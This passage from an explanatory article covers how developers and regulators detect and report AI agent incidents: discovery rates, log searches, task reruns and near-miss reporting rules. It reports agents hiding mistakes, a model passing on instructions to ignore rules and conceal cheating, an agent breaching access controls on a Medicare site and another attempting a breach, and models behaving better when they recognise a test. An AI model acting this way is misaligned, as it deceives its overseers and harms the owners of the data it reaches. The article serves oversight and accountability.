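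The developers concede much of this. NDTV reports that OpenAI said the six accounts of misbehaving models it published in September 2026 were not a comprehensive list and did not show how often such behaviour occurs. Anthropic acknowledges that it has limited knowledge of the systems customers build on its models. For instance, it can't tell whether the financial trades that Claude orders are executed.

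The share of incidents discovered may also be lowest for the worst behaviour. OpenAI's six cases include models that hid mistakes from users and a model that passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal cheating. A robotaxi with faulty software may hit a parked car, but it won't try to conceal the collision. With agents, the fault that causes harm could also make the harm harder to find, so a low rate of known incidents is weaker evidence of safety for a model that might deceive people than for one that only makes mistakes.

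A developer can deal with this in its risk report by estimating $d$. It could plant fake incidents in its records and count how many its monitoring finds, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands for its testers. The estimate would be too optimistic if real incidents were better hidden than the planted ones.

### Searching old logs and rerunning tasks

Developers can search the full text of what agents did, which is a big advantage over cars. An agent's commands and messages take up little space, whereas road vehicles generate far more data than anyone can easily store. OpenAI's retrospective review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age.

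Searching on this scale requires software that rarely raises false alarms. Suppose 100 runs in a billion contain a serious breach. A search that finds 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless runs will produce about 10,000 false alarms, which a team could check. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it will produce about a million.

A search can also miss problems because of the signs it looks for. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for misbehaviour, guided by signs that the user's mood had worsened. This can find problems that nobody reported, but it can miss mistakes that users never noticed, since they would have had no reason to get upset.

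Outsiders can find much less evidence of agent incidents than of car crashes. A crash leaves visible damage, but an agent can copy a file without changing the original, and the file's owner may never look at the server's records. The German wiki was unusual because it kept a public edit history. Most agent incidents have no equivalent of the insurance claims used to check Waymo's count.

Developers can also rerun a task to estimate what an intervention prevented. They restore a copy of the files, return the agent to the moment before a person stopped it and let it continue 100 times. If it deletes the database in 30 of those runs, there is about a 30% chance that stopping it prevented the deletion. Developers don't need to model how other people would react if the task is confined to a set of files, whereas Waymo does when it replays a takeover.

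The method works less well when a task involves other people or live websites, because a developer can't restore them to an earlier state. A model may also recognise the copy as a test and behave better than it would have in the original task. In that case, a developer could see 100 harmless reruns and wrongly conclude that the intervention had been unnecessary.

Some events are hard to classify as tests or real use. The Medicare breach happened during training and evaluation, but the website was real. Anthropic believes that many apparent data thefts in its customers' traffic are tests. A record limited to deployed products would leave out the Medicare breach and might wrongly include those tests.

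### What incident rules say about near-misses

Reporting rules for AI mostly cover events that did harm. California's 2025 frontier-AI law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines mostly by actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The definition also covers something like a near-miss, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach would probably not count as a critical safety incident, since it injured nobody and there is no public evidence that the model deceived OpenAI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a procedure for identifying critical safety incidents and reporting them outside the company.

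The European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into either category.

OpenAI's voluntary rules are broader because they cover some unexpected or concerning behaviour that did no harm. Under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams assess whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable.

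Cases that affect someone outside the company go on this slowest track, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI says it will publish an initial notice as soon as possible, and there are good reasons not to describe a security weakness before its owner has fixed it. But the public may hear about a harmless oddity within days and a breach only after months. The Medicare case was not among the first six reports, although OpenAI had known about it for at least five weeks.

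Australia's government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting of breaches. A rule limited to successful breaches would leave out the agent's failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare. A law could require a count of all attempts to get past access controls, including failed ones. Software could compile most of that count from logs. Developers would also need to report how they detected the attempts, because a stricter classifier would find more of them even if the agents had not changed.
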